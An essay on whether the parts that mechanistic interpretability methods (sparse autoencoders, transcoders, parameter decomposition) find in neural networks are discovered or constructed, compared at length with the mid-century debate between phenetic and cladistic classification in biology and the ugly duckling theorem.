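# Are the mechanisms found in neural networks discovered or constructed?

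## How networks are decomposed and how organisms are classified

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they usually do not know what computation it produces. To find out, researchers usually begin by splitting the network into parts small enough to study one at a time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this step decomposition and ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which presupposes that the network has natural divisions.

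Different settings of a single method can yield different parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed one small language model in several ways. Some of these used transcoders, which replace a piece of the network with a large collection of simple units, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers set the maximum number of units in advance. Nearly all the units were used whether the maximum was about 4,000 or about 32,000, so the number of parts "in the network" was roughly the number the researchers had allowed. When they tried their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), with maximums that differed by a factor of eight, it used 6,500 to 7,000 parts each time.

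The steady count is not enough to show that VPD found the network's real parts while the transcoders made theirs up. The count could stay the same while the parts changed, and the allowance is only one of VPD's settings. The method also balances five training objectives, and Bushnaq and colleagues write that they are not confident they chose the best ones. In a footnote, they add that anyone who speaks of "ground truth" mechanisms must first accept that such things exist outside toy networks. Biologists argued for decades about a similar question, whether groups of organisms exist in nature or are created by the people who classify them.

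### Weights, activations and neurons

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which vary with the input. The calculation runs through a series of *layers*. In the simplest kind of layer, each *neuron* multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The activations of a layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

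Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the *residual stream*. Every layer has an attention module, whose "heads" move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the stream. The stream at any layer is therefore the input vector plus everything the modules have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The model in the VPD experiment is a small transformer with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters.

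Researchers have found neurons in image models that respond to curves and to little else, but neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to a proper name in one context and to a city, a date format or a piece of program code in others. Researchers call this *polysemanticity*, and Sharkey and colleagues report it in attention heads too. Neurons and heads come with the architecture, so using them as units would have let researchers find a network's parts without choosing them. Once researchers stop using neurons and heads as units, they need some other rule for picking parts.

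### Superposition

The usual explanation of polysemanticity is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses such directions can represent more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

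In the simplest demonstration, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

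In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers on each neighbour at cos 72°, about 0.31, and on the two directions further away at cos 144°, about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference, but the positive interference remains as noise, which the network has to tolerate or filter out in some other way. If features are rare, two seldom occur together, so the noise does little harm. The arrangement also makes the neurons polysemantic, because each neuron is one of the two axes of the plane, and at least four of the five directions have some component along any given axis.

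For large language models this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show superposition, and cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons.

The word "feature" is also hard to define, which bears directly on whether anyone discovers features. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but then a mixture such as "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude anything a protein-folding model has learned that chemists have not. They loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition depends on what networks do rather than on what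 people understand, as a realist would want, but nobody can check it on the network being studied.

### Features, circuits and parameter components

If an activation vector is the sum of a few feature directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that does this. It turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called *latents*, and then rebuilds the vector from the list as *D*(*z*). In the standard version, training minimises the average of

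‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

over a large body of text. The first term is the error of the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the activity of the latents, so that a solution with few active latents scores better. The researcher sets λ, which fixes how much error is worth trading for sparsity, and also sets the length of the list, known as the dictionary size. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and it may or may not match a feature that the network itself uses. Transcoders apply the same idea to a step of computation: they take the input of an MLP and predict its output. Both tools tend to break broad latents into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, which is what happened in the opening example.

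A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's computation that is supposed to carry out some behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search. In one, researchers collect a dataset that exercises a capability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of components that preserves the network's performance on it. In the other, they take a single prompt and trace how features combine to produce the answer. Both kinds of circuit depend on the earlier choice of nodes, so any doubt about whether latents are real also applies to circuits built from them. Circuits can also depend on which dataset researchers choose and how much performance they require the circuit to preserve.

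*Parameter components* divide the weights instead of the activations. If all of a network's weights are written as one long vector, the components are vectors that add up to it. Bushnaq and colleagues require that as few components as possible matter for any given input, that removing any combination of the others preserve the output, and that each component be as simple as possible. They note that without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. In practice, VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the incoming activations and outputs one direction. The published decomposition provided 38,912 pieces for 24 matrices. Just under 10,000 were used, by a looser threshold than the one behind the 6,500 to 7,000 above, and a typical token needed 205 of them.

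The method requires a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) propose a variant that requires less, because it looks only for the components that process chosen inputs and groups everything else into one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the styling language of web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had taken. The choice of CSS reflects the investigators' interests, but that alone doesn't make the resulting components any less real, just as a botanist's interest in orchids doesn't make orchids a convention.

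### Ablation and patching

Researchers test a proposed part of a network by changing it and observing the output. They can *ablate* the part, which means setting it to zero, replacing it with its average value, or turning it down. They can also *patch* an activation, which means running the network on two inputs and copying the activation from one run into the other. Suppose a network completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If copying one activation from a run on the same sentence about France changes the answer to "Paris", then that activation carries information about the country.

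It is easy to overstate what such a test shows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations correlate with refusal, researchers can conclude only that refusal can be read off them. If overwriting those activations makes the model refuse more often, they can conclude that intervening there changes refusal on the prompts tested. They cannot conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since intervening on other structures in the same network may work equally well, or that the effect will hold up against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal.

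Whether a component counts as necessary can also depend on what else the researcher removes at the same time. Suppose components A and B push the output in opposite directions on some input and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the output. A and B would therefore pass as idle under an ablation test that removes all the supposedly idle components together, but count as necessary under VPD's test, which requires every combination of removals to be harmless. Both tests are reasonable, and although there is a good case for preferring VPD's, which is stricter and harder to fool, researchers still need to argue for that choice.

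### Characters, trees and wings

*Systematics* is the branch of biology that classifies organisms and reconstructs their relationships. Systematists compare organisms by their *characters*, which are traits such as the presence of feathers or the base at a particular site in the DNA. Today they mainly produce evolutionary trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) explains that the branches of a tree are lineages and the nodes where they split are common ancestors. An ancestor together with all its descendants is a *clade*. Mammals are a clade. All mammals, and no other animals, have mammary glands, hair and three small bones in the middle ear, and the best explanation is that they inherited these traits from one ancestor.

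Biologists have disagreed about whether groups should be clades. From the late 1950s, the *phenetic* school grouped organisms by overall similarity. Pheneticists doubted that anyone knew enough about ancestry to base a classification on it, and they wanted a repeatable procedure to replace the judgment of eminent specialists. The *cladistic* school, which followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig, accepted only clades and inferred them from shared derived characters, meaning traits that first appeared in the ancestor of the group. An older camp around Ernst Mayr rejected both approaches. Mayr knew that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but he still classed them with lizards as reptiles because birds had acquired such distinctive adaptations. He and the cladists agreed about the genealogy of crocodiles but disagreed about what a classification should record.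 The cladists' view has largely prevailed.

Only some similarities between organisms are evidence of common descent. The anatomist Richard Owen introduced the modern term *homologue* in 1843, before Darwin, for the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". On the modern definition, given in Brigandt's *Homology*, structures in two species are homologous if they derive from the same structure in the common ancestor. Similarity that was not inherited from a common ancestor is called *homoplasy*. It can arise when separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, or when one lineage reverts to an ancestral state it had lost.

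Bird and bat wings, the standard example, are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. Their bones correspond to those of the human arm, and all three animals inherited these bones from a shared ancestor. But flight evolved separately in birds and bats. NCSE's *What is Homology?*, a page by an American science education group, explains that bats fly on skin stretched across their finger bones, while birds have fused those bones and get their lift from feathers. A group made up of birds and bats, the "flying tetrapods", is therefore artificial by cladistic standards, however much its members have in common.

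Thanukos (2008), in *Bringing Homologies Into Focus*, argues that, in general, a claim of homology means little unless it specifies which organisms and which aspect of the trait are being compared. Traits can also be homologous at one level but not at another. Brigandt's example is *pax-6*, an inherited gene that helps build the eyes of both insects and vertebrates, even though those eyes evolved separately. Similarly, two networks might share a behaviour but not activations, or have similar activations produced by quite different weights.

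### Existence, uniqueness and usefulness

Once a biologist has specified which aspect of the wing is in question, the answer depends on whether the common ancestor had that structure, not on the biologist's choices. *Realism* about decompositions is the corresponding view that some decompositions of a network are correct because of facts about the network that do not depend on the investigator's choices. *Conventionalism* is the view that the investigator's purposes or criteria, not the network, settle the choice among decompositions that fit well. The dispute becomes confused when people treat three questions about a set of parts as one: whether the parts exist, whether the division into them is unique, and whether it is useful.

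A reported part exists if it corresponds to something in the network and is not an artefact of the method. A division into parts is unique if the evidence and the agreed criteria single it out, ignoring trivial differences such as the order of the parts. Statisticians call this uniqueness *identifiability*, and Joshi and colleagues note that it is about what one can recover from the evidence, "not about what entities exist". Existence and uniqueness are independent. For example, sorting species alphabetically yields exactly one classification, but that classification corresponds to nothing in biology.

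In the reverse case, the parts are there but are not unique. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix is the identity, so it passes every vector on unchanged. This matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one that passes on the horizontal part of a vector and one that passes on the vertical part. It is also the sum of two rank-one pieces that each pass on the part along one of the two diagonals. Both sums are exact and have two pieces, so the weights give no reason to prefer either. If the inputs always lie along one diagonal or the other, each input activates only one of the diagonal pieces but both the horizontal and vertical pieces. A rule that favors fewer active parts will then pick the diagonal pieces. This choice depends on the data, because the same rule would pick the horizontal and vertical pieces for the same weights if the inputs lay along the axes.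 A realist can reply that a network's mechanisms are relative to the inputs it handles. That seems fair, but then the facts that make a decomposition correct are not facts about the weights alone.

Usefulness is easier to establish than either. Engineers have found directions in activation space that induce refusal when added to a model's activations, and this works whether or not other directions in the same model would have the same effect. In biology, someone who studies collisions with wind turbines has good reason to group birds and bats together. So a successful application shows that a decomposition captures something that matters for the task, but another decomposition might have worked equally well. VPD's steady count of parts bears on uniqueness, but only weakly, since two decompositions can have the same number of parts without having the same parts.

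The analogy between decomposing networks and classifying organisms could fail over ancestry. Organisms have ancestors, and a tree is right or wrong depending on how they actually descended. Two networks trained separately from scratch have no common ancestor from which their parts could descend, and it isn't clear what, if anything, would make one division of a network correct in the way that ancestry makes a tree correct. Interpretability researchers also have advantages that systematists lack. They can remove any part of a network, train the network again, or build one whose mechanisms they know in advance. A lesson from biology therefore applies to a step of a decomposition only if the reason behind it also holds for networks. Researchers need to check this separately for measures of similarity, for the preference for the simplest account, and for what it means when the same part appears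 twice.

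## Why grouping organisms by overall similarity was not objective

The biostatistician Robert Sokal and the microbiologist Peter Sneath set out the pheneticists' procedure in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), which they revised in 1973. A taxonomist scores each organism on many characters from many parts of the body, gives every character the same weight, and computes a similarity coefficient for each pair of organisms. A clustering procedure then joins the most similar organisms into groups, and those groups into larger ones, producing a tree diagram called a phenogram. To get a classification, the taxonomist cuts across the phenogram at a chosen level of similarity.

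Pheneticists deliberately kept ancestry out of the phenogram, so it is not a family tree. They thought taxonomists who used ancestry were arguing in a circle, inferring it from similarities and then using it to decide which similarities mattered. Sneath also had a practical reason to leave ancestry out, because he worked on bacteria, whose evolutionary history biologists could barely reconstruct at the time. Pheneticists meant equal weighting to remove another source of prejudice, the old habit of treating a few characters as "essential". If the procedure needed no theory about which characters mattered, two people who disagreed about evolution could still arrive at the same classification.

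The botanist L. A. S. Johnson attacked this promise in "Rainbow's End", his 1968 presidential address to the Linnean Society of New South Wales. He thought the computer methods could be useful, especially for tables too large to take in by eye. But he denied that they were objective, because taxonomists had to make subjective decisions before the computer had any data to analyze.

### The same table, two classifications

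Suppose a taxonomist scores three species on ten traits, each either present or absent. Species X has only trait 1, Y has only trait 5, and Z has traits 1 to 4. The *simple matching* coefficient is the share of the ten traits on which two species agree, whether both have the trait or both lack it. The *Jaccard* coefficient leaves out shared absences. It divides the number of traits both species have by the number at least one has.

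| Pair | Both have | Only one has | Neither has | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| X and Z | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Simple matching pairs X with Y, two species that share no traits, while Jaccard pairs X with Z. Both calculations use the same table and are done correctly, and neither weights one character above another.

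Each coefficient can be defended. Beetles and oysters both lack feathers, and it would be odd to call them similar for that reason. But when a lineage loses a trait its ancestors had, as snakes lost their legs, the absence is as informative as a presence. Johnson made this point against the coefficients that favour presences, and he also asked what counts as an absence. A taxonomist can score the same fact as "wings: absent" or "winglessness: present".

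Scoring decisions like this can reverse the result. If the taxonomist records traits 6 to 10 as their opposites, so that all three species now "have" them, the Jaccard coefficient rises to 5/7 (about 0.71) for X and Y and to 6/9 (about 0.67) for X and Z, so Jaccard now pairs X with Y. This relabelling doesn't affect simple matching, but another decision can. Suppose traits 2, 3 and 4 always occur together, and the taxonomist decides that they are one trait described three times. With eight characters instead of ten, X and Y agree on six (0.75) and X and Z agree on seven (0.875), so simple matching now pairs X with Z.

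### Decisions before and after the coefficient

Johnson listed eight such decisions, starting with the choice of organisms and of characters relevant to the taxonomist's interests. Others include how finely to divide the characters, how to sample them and what scale to measure them on. The taxonomist also has to decide which parts correspond to which. Johnson's example was the leaves of mosses, cycads and lycopods (clubmosses and their relatives). Comparing their surface areas is reasonable in a study of photosynthesis but hardly so in a study of ancestry, because most botanists think these leaves evolved separately. So a table of characters already contains judgments about homology, and pheneticists could not avoid them by postponing evolutionary theory until after the clustering.

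Some characters apply to only some of the organisms. Johnson thought it sensible to give a snake a limb length of zero, since other reptiles have limbs to compare. But he thought limb length did not apply to an amphioxus, a small, limbless, fishlike animal. Blood pigments raise the same problem when one of the animals has no blood. The taxonomist has to redefine the character, reweight it or leave the comparison out, and each option changes the similarity coefficient.

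A taxonomist who uses measurements must also choose a formula for distance. Suppose one plant differs from a reference plant by 3 units on each of two characters, and another differs by 5 units on one character and not at all on the other. The first plant is closer to the reference in straight-line (Euclidean) distance, at about 4.2 against 5. It is farther away in "Manhattan" distance, which adds up the differences, at 6 against 5. Some pheneticists called the Euclidean measure the "true distance". Johnson replied that it seems natural because people are used to physical space, and that this is no reason to expect it to suit a space whose dimensions are leaf length and petal number.

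Even when all the distances are settled, the clustering rule can change the groups. Suppose a taxonomist wants to sort four plants, with leaves 10, 12, 15 and 19 mm long, into two groups. Any sensible rule first joins the 10 mm and 12 mm plants. If the distance to a group is the distance to its nearest member, the 15 mm plant is 3 mm from that pair and 4 mm from the 19 mm plant, so it joins the pair. If the distance to a group is the distance to its farthest member, the 15 mm plant is 5 mm from the pair, so it joins the 19 mm plant instead.

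These differences also appeared in practice. Johnson cited ten publications from 1964 to 1967 in which different numerical methods produced considerably different classifications from the same data. The methods sometimes agreed on the main divisions of a group, but he remarked that taxonomists seldom doubted those anyway. Numerical work had improved the classification of the heath family, Ericaceae, although the system it replaced was almost a century old. In one large group of fungi, the basidiomycetes, Johnson judged the results thoroughly unsatisfactory, probably because separate lineages had evolved similar forms. These assessments are not entirely neutral, because he judged phenetic classifications partly by how well they matched inferred ancestry, which pheneticists had not set out to recover. The disagreements among the numerical methods are better evidence against objectivity, because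 they do not depend on what a classification is for.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Johnson thought it impossible for a pheneticist to count every character and so avoid choosing among them, because any object has infinitely many attributes. He compared the positive integers (1, 2, 3, 4, …) with the odd ones (1, 3, 5, 7, …). If one compares them position by position, only the first entries match, so the share of matches falls towards zero as the comparison goes on. If one instead checks whether each positive integer belongs to both sets, half of them do. The similarity of the two sets therefore depends on how one compares them.

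Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved that even with a finite list of traits, any two distinguishable objects are as similar as any other two if every predicate counts equally. A predicate here is anything that is true or false of an object, such as "has wings" or "has wings or lacks teeth". Watanabe called this the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

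The proof needs only counting. Start with *k* traits, each present or absent. A complete description settles every trait, so there are *n* = 2^*k* possible complete descriptions. Count predicates that apply to exactly the same descriptions as one predicate, so that "winged" and "not wingless" do not count twice. Each predicate built from the traits with "and", "or" and "not" then corresponds to a set of complete descriptions, namely those it applies to, and each set corresponds to a predicate. A set of *n* things has 2^*n* subsets, so there are 2^*n* predicates. (One of them applies to nothing and another to everything, but including them does no harm.)

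Two organisms that differ in at least one trait have different complete descriptions, *a* and *b*. A predicate applies to both organisms if its set contains both *a* and *b*. Each of the other *n* − 2 descriptions may be in the set or out of it, which gives 2^(*n*−2) shared predicates. By the same reasoning, 2^(*n*−2) predicates apply only to the first organism, the same number apply only to the second, and the same number apply to neither. These numbers depend only on *n*, so they are the same whether the organisms differ in one trait or in all of them.

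With two traits there are four complete descriptions and 16 predicates, and any two distinguishable organisms share exactly four of those predicates. With the ten traits of the earlier example, X shares 2^1022 predicates with Y and the same number with Z. Simple matching over all the predicates gives a similarity of 1/2 for every pair, and Jaccard gives 1/3. The traits that set Z apart from Y are still among the predicates, but other predicates now balance them. "Has exactly one of the ten traits" applies to X and Y but not to Z, and "has trait 2 or trait 5" applies to Y and Z but not to X.

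The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar result in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" by counting classes of things. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the pair and the trio. Blumson notes in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that Goodman's argument assumes that every class corresponds to a property. Watanabe's version starts from predicates and does not need this assumption.

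### Why contrived predicates are hard to exclude

Excluding artificial compounds such as "has trait 2 or trait 5" does not make similarity objective, because which traits are simple depends on the vocabulary. Suppose there are two traits, *p* and *q*, and three organisms. A has both traits, B has only *q*, and C has neither. A differs from B in one trait and from C in two, so A is more similar to B. The same organisms can also be described by *p* and a new trait *r*, which an organism has when it has both *p* and *q* or neither. A then has both *p* and *r*, B has neither, and C has only *r*. In this vocabulary A differs from C in one trait and from B in two, so A is more similar to C. The new description loses no information, since *q* can be defined from *p* and *r* just as *r* was defined from *p* and *q*. Someone who started with *p* and *r* could therefore call *q* the artificial compound.

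Goodman's better-known puzzle about "grue" works in the same way. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the rest. "Grue" looks contrived to an English speaker, but in a language that has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" needs a date in its definition. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as two cases of a single relativity rooted in logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

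Many philosophers respond that only some predicates stand for genuine properties. Blumson argues that shortening the list of properties is not enough. If only complete descriptions count as properties, for instance, no two distinguishable organisms share any, so every pair is again equally similar. He argues that David Armstrong's influential account, which allows "and" but not "or" or "not" in forming properties, has the same result. Blumson's own solution is to count every property but weight each by how natural or important it is.

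Equal weighting was therefore not objective, because somebody first had to choose the characters. A pheneticist who scores ten characters gives each of them a weight of one and every other predicate a weight of zero. 37steps, a pattern-recognition blog that presents the theorem for any number of binary features, points out that using a given set of features is already a bias, so somebody must have a good idea of which ones to choose.

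The theorem still allows an objective measure of similarity if some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks, and the measure weights them correctly. A realist can coherently hold this view, but it requires a theory of which properties are natural, and pheneticists had promised a classification that needed no such theory. The philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny went further and called classifying by overall similarity hopeless. They seem right about *overall* similarity, but the argument does not apply to similarity in a stated respect, such as the arrangement of bones in a forelimb.

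### What repeatability is worth

Pheneticists had good replies to some of these objections. They never proposed to count every predicate, and a taxonomist can publish the characters, coefficient and clustering rule. Others can then repeat the calculation or test how changing one choice affects the result. Critics had much less to check when a specialist grouped two genera on the basis of long experience. This openness was an advance, even if Johnson was right that a procedure can be repeatable without being phenetic.

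They could also expect results to become more stable as the number of characters grew. Johnson accepted this for a limited case, in which a taxonomist has already fixed a pool of characters, a way of matching them and a coefficient. Two species then have a definite similarity over that pool, and the taxonomist can estimate it from a sample. If they match on 80% of the pool, an estimate from a random sample of 100 characters will typically be off by about four percentage points, and one from 10,000 characters by less than half a point.

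But the estimate converges on the value for that pool. Johnson observed that for a collection of everyday objects, one could choose a large pool of attributes that all reflect where the objects came from. Almost any random sample from the pool would then group the objects by place of origin. The grouping would be stable across samples, but the person who chose the pool would have determined it. A larger sample also doesn't settle which coefficient to use. If the ten characters became a thousand in the same proportions, simple matching would still pair X with Y, and Jaccard would still pair X with Z.

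It would be more impressive if pools of characters chosen for different reasons, such as the anatomy of larvae and the chemistry of adults, gave the same groups. Organisms do show such agreement, and both sides knew it. Johnson's opponents J. S. L. Gilmour and S. M. Walters wrote that general-purpose classifications are possible only where some powerful factor makes many attributes vary together, and they took that factor in biology to be phylogeny, the history of descent. Agreement between independent pools is therefore evidence of a common cause. Where phenetic classifications worked, they did so largely because of ancestry, which pheneticists had kept out of the procedure.

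Johnson thought ancestry could give classification a firmer basis than similarity because organisms have only one evolutionary history, which does not depend on what anyone later chooses to measure. He did not think using ancestry was viciously circular, because taxonomists can revise a proposed history using fossils, development and ecology, and some of these checks do not rely on overall resemblance. For example, flowers adapted to pollination by birds cannot be older than birds. But he denied that there was one best classification, because the order of branching does not show how much each lineage changed afterward. Inferring that order also requires a method, and cladists came to rely on parsimony, which has its own assumptions.

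A result is *repeatable* if others who make the same choices get it, and *independent of the investigator's choices* if people who make different reasonable choices get it too. Pheneticists achieved repeatability and presented it as objectivity. Independence is harder to establish because someone has to decide which choices are reasonable, but it comes in degrees, and investigators can test it by varying their choices. We have more reason to think a group exists outside the method if it appears under both coefficients and several clustering rules than if it appears under a single setting.

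None of the arguments against phenetics depends on organisms having ancestors, so they apply equally to neural networks. A researcher who clusters parameter subcomponents also has to decide what makes two of them similar. If a transcoder uses nearly every unit it is allowed, it will do so again for anyone who sets the same maximum. Unlike with a table of characters, researchers can intervene on a network and give more weight to the differences that change its output. This is a theory of which differences matter, and experiments can inform it, but researchers still have to choose which inputs to test and which changes in output to count.

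## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of dictionary size

Sparse autoencoders raise the pheneticists' problem again. Repeating the training with the same activations, settings and random seed should produce the same latents, but somebody has to choose the settings, including the dictionary size. If a network has definite features of its own, we should be able to say which dictionary sizes reveal them.

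### What each setting decides

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector *h* into *m* latents:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

Each row of the matrix *W* picks out one pattern in *h*, and the ReLU sets the latent to zero when the pattern is weak or absent. The decoder then adds up *m* fixed directions, each multiplied by its latent:

*D*(*z*) = *b*′ + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Training adjusts *W*, the directions and the two bias vectors to minimise the loss given earlier, which is the squared error of *D*(*z*) plus λ times the sum of the latents. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could halve every latent and double every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

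The dictionary size *m* limits how many directions the SAE has, and λ sets the penalty for using them. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. In both cases, researchers report the average number of active latents per token, known as L0. Size and sparsity interact because a larger dictionary can include a direction that closely fits a common combination, so that one latent can replace two.

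The loss does not depend on what the network later does with *h*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore treats the decoder's directions only as candidate estimates of feature directions.

### The early hope and feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features and that smaller dictionaries return a coarser "summary" of it, but they took no position on whether models are really composed of features. If the conjecture were right, the "correct" dictionary size would matter little, since adding latents would give more detail. When the AI company Anthropic announced the paper, it described the next main obstacle to interpreting large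 models as "engineering rather than science".

The conjecture was partly a response to *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and saw that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

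These subdivisions were not arbitrary. The digit latent raised the probability of another digit much less than that of other base64 characters. This is correct because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit standing alone is seldom followed by another. The network was using this distinction, though nobody had thought to look for it. The network may still have a general representation of base64, even though the larger dictionary divided base64 among three latents.

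### Adding latents from one dictionary to another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find *canonical* units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

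Their method, *SAE stitching*, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the latent duplicates information already there, the error rises because the combined SAE counts it twice, producing 2*v* where the small SAE already produced the correct vector *v*. Leask and colleagues call the informative latents *novel latents* and the duplicates *reconstruction latents*.

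Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds after exploring the data, and the GPT-2 threshold predicted fairly well which latents would reduce the error.

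The 1,536-latent dictionary, for example, had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary, whose closest directions had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents for the ones they resembled. Both changes reduced the error on average, and the swaps also reduced the number of active latents.

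The smaller dictionaries therefore missed some information altogether. This counts against part of the 2023 conjecture, on which small dictionaries cover roughly the same territory as the idealised features, only less specifically. It does not affect the claim about an unlimited dictionary, because stitching only compares one dictionary with a larger one and so cannot show that no dictionary is complete. The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with a list of atomic features, because such a list should not grow by combining existing entries, which is the reverse of splitting them. Some of these latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them, as it might combine a colour and a shape.

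### What the "Einstein" latent is made of

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether latents in large dictionaries are compounds. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 "meta-latents" and reconstructed each of 49,152 directions from about four of them. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

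This is decent evidence that many large-dictionary latents share components and so are not atomic in the geometric sense. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity settings, so its parts are not clearly more basic than the latents it divides. The experiment did not examine how later layers use the Einstein direction, and they might respond to it as a unit even though a researcher can write it as a sum.

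The two experiments together make a good case against calling any of these dictionaries canonical, because the small ones leave things out and the large ones contain compounds. But the experiments do not rule out that the network has canonical units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

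Later results support that advice. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four models facts about invented authors and then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They divided the resulting rise in loss on that author by the rise on the others, so a higher ratio means more selective forgetting. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to about 64,000 raised the ratio from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama 3.2 1B, but lowered it from 2.34 to 2.03 in GPT-2 Small. The best size therefore depended on the model. A realist can accept this, since a larger network may well have more features to separate, but the result does not support the idea of a single correct size.

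### Feature absorption

Splitting replaces a broad latent with narrower ones. In *feature absorption*, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire in some of the cases it seems to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", which activated a separate latent instead.

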